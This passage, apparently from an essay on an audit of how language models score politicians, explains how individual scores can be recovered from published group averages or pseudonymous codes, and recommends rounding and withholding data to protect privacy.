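The 269 politicians on the right and far right have an average score of −0.052, or about −0.049 without Trump. The formula puts Trump's score at 269 × (−0.052) − 268 × (−0.049), or about −0.86, which is close to his actual score of −0.87. The match is partly luck, because rounding the averages to three decimal places could put the result off by up to 0.27. With five decimal places, the error would be less than 0.003. Researchers who want to keep individual scores private should therefore round their averages and avoid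 publishing averages for the same group with and without one member.

Replacing names with codes, as Prabhakaran and colleagues in effect did in their chart, keeps the individual scores visible and protects people from casual readers, but it protects them less well from determined ones. If a code appears next to a person's gender, country and party position, those details may fit only one politician on the list. Even without them, anyone with the templates, the names and the same open models could rerun the test and recover the scores. The audit's settings allowed little randomness, so a rerun should give nearly the same numbers. Codes offer real secrecy only if the researchers also withhold the list of names, but then nobody else can check whether it contains the right people.
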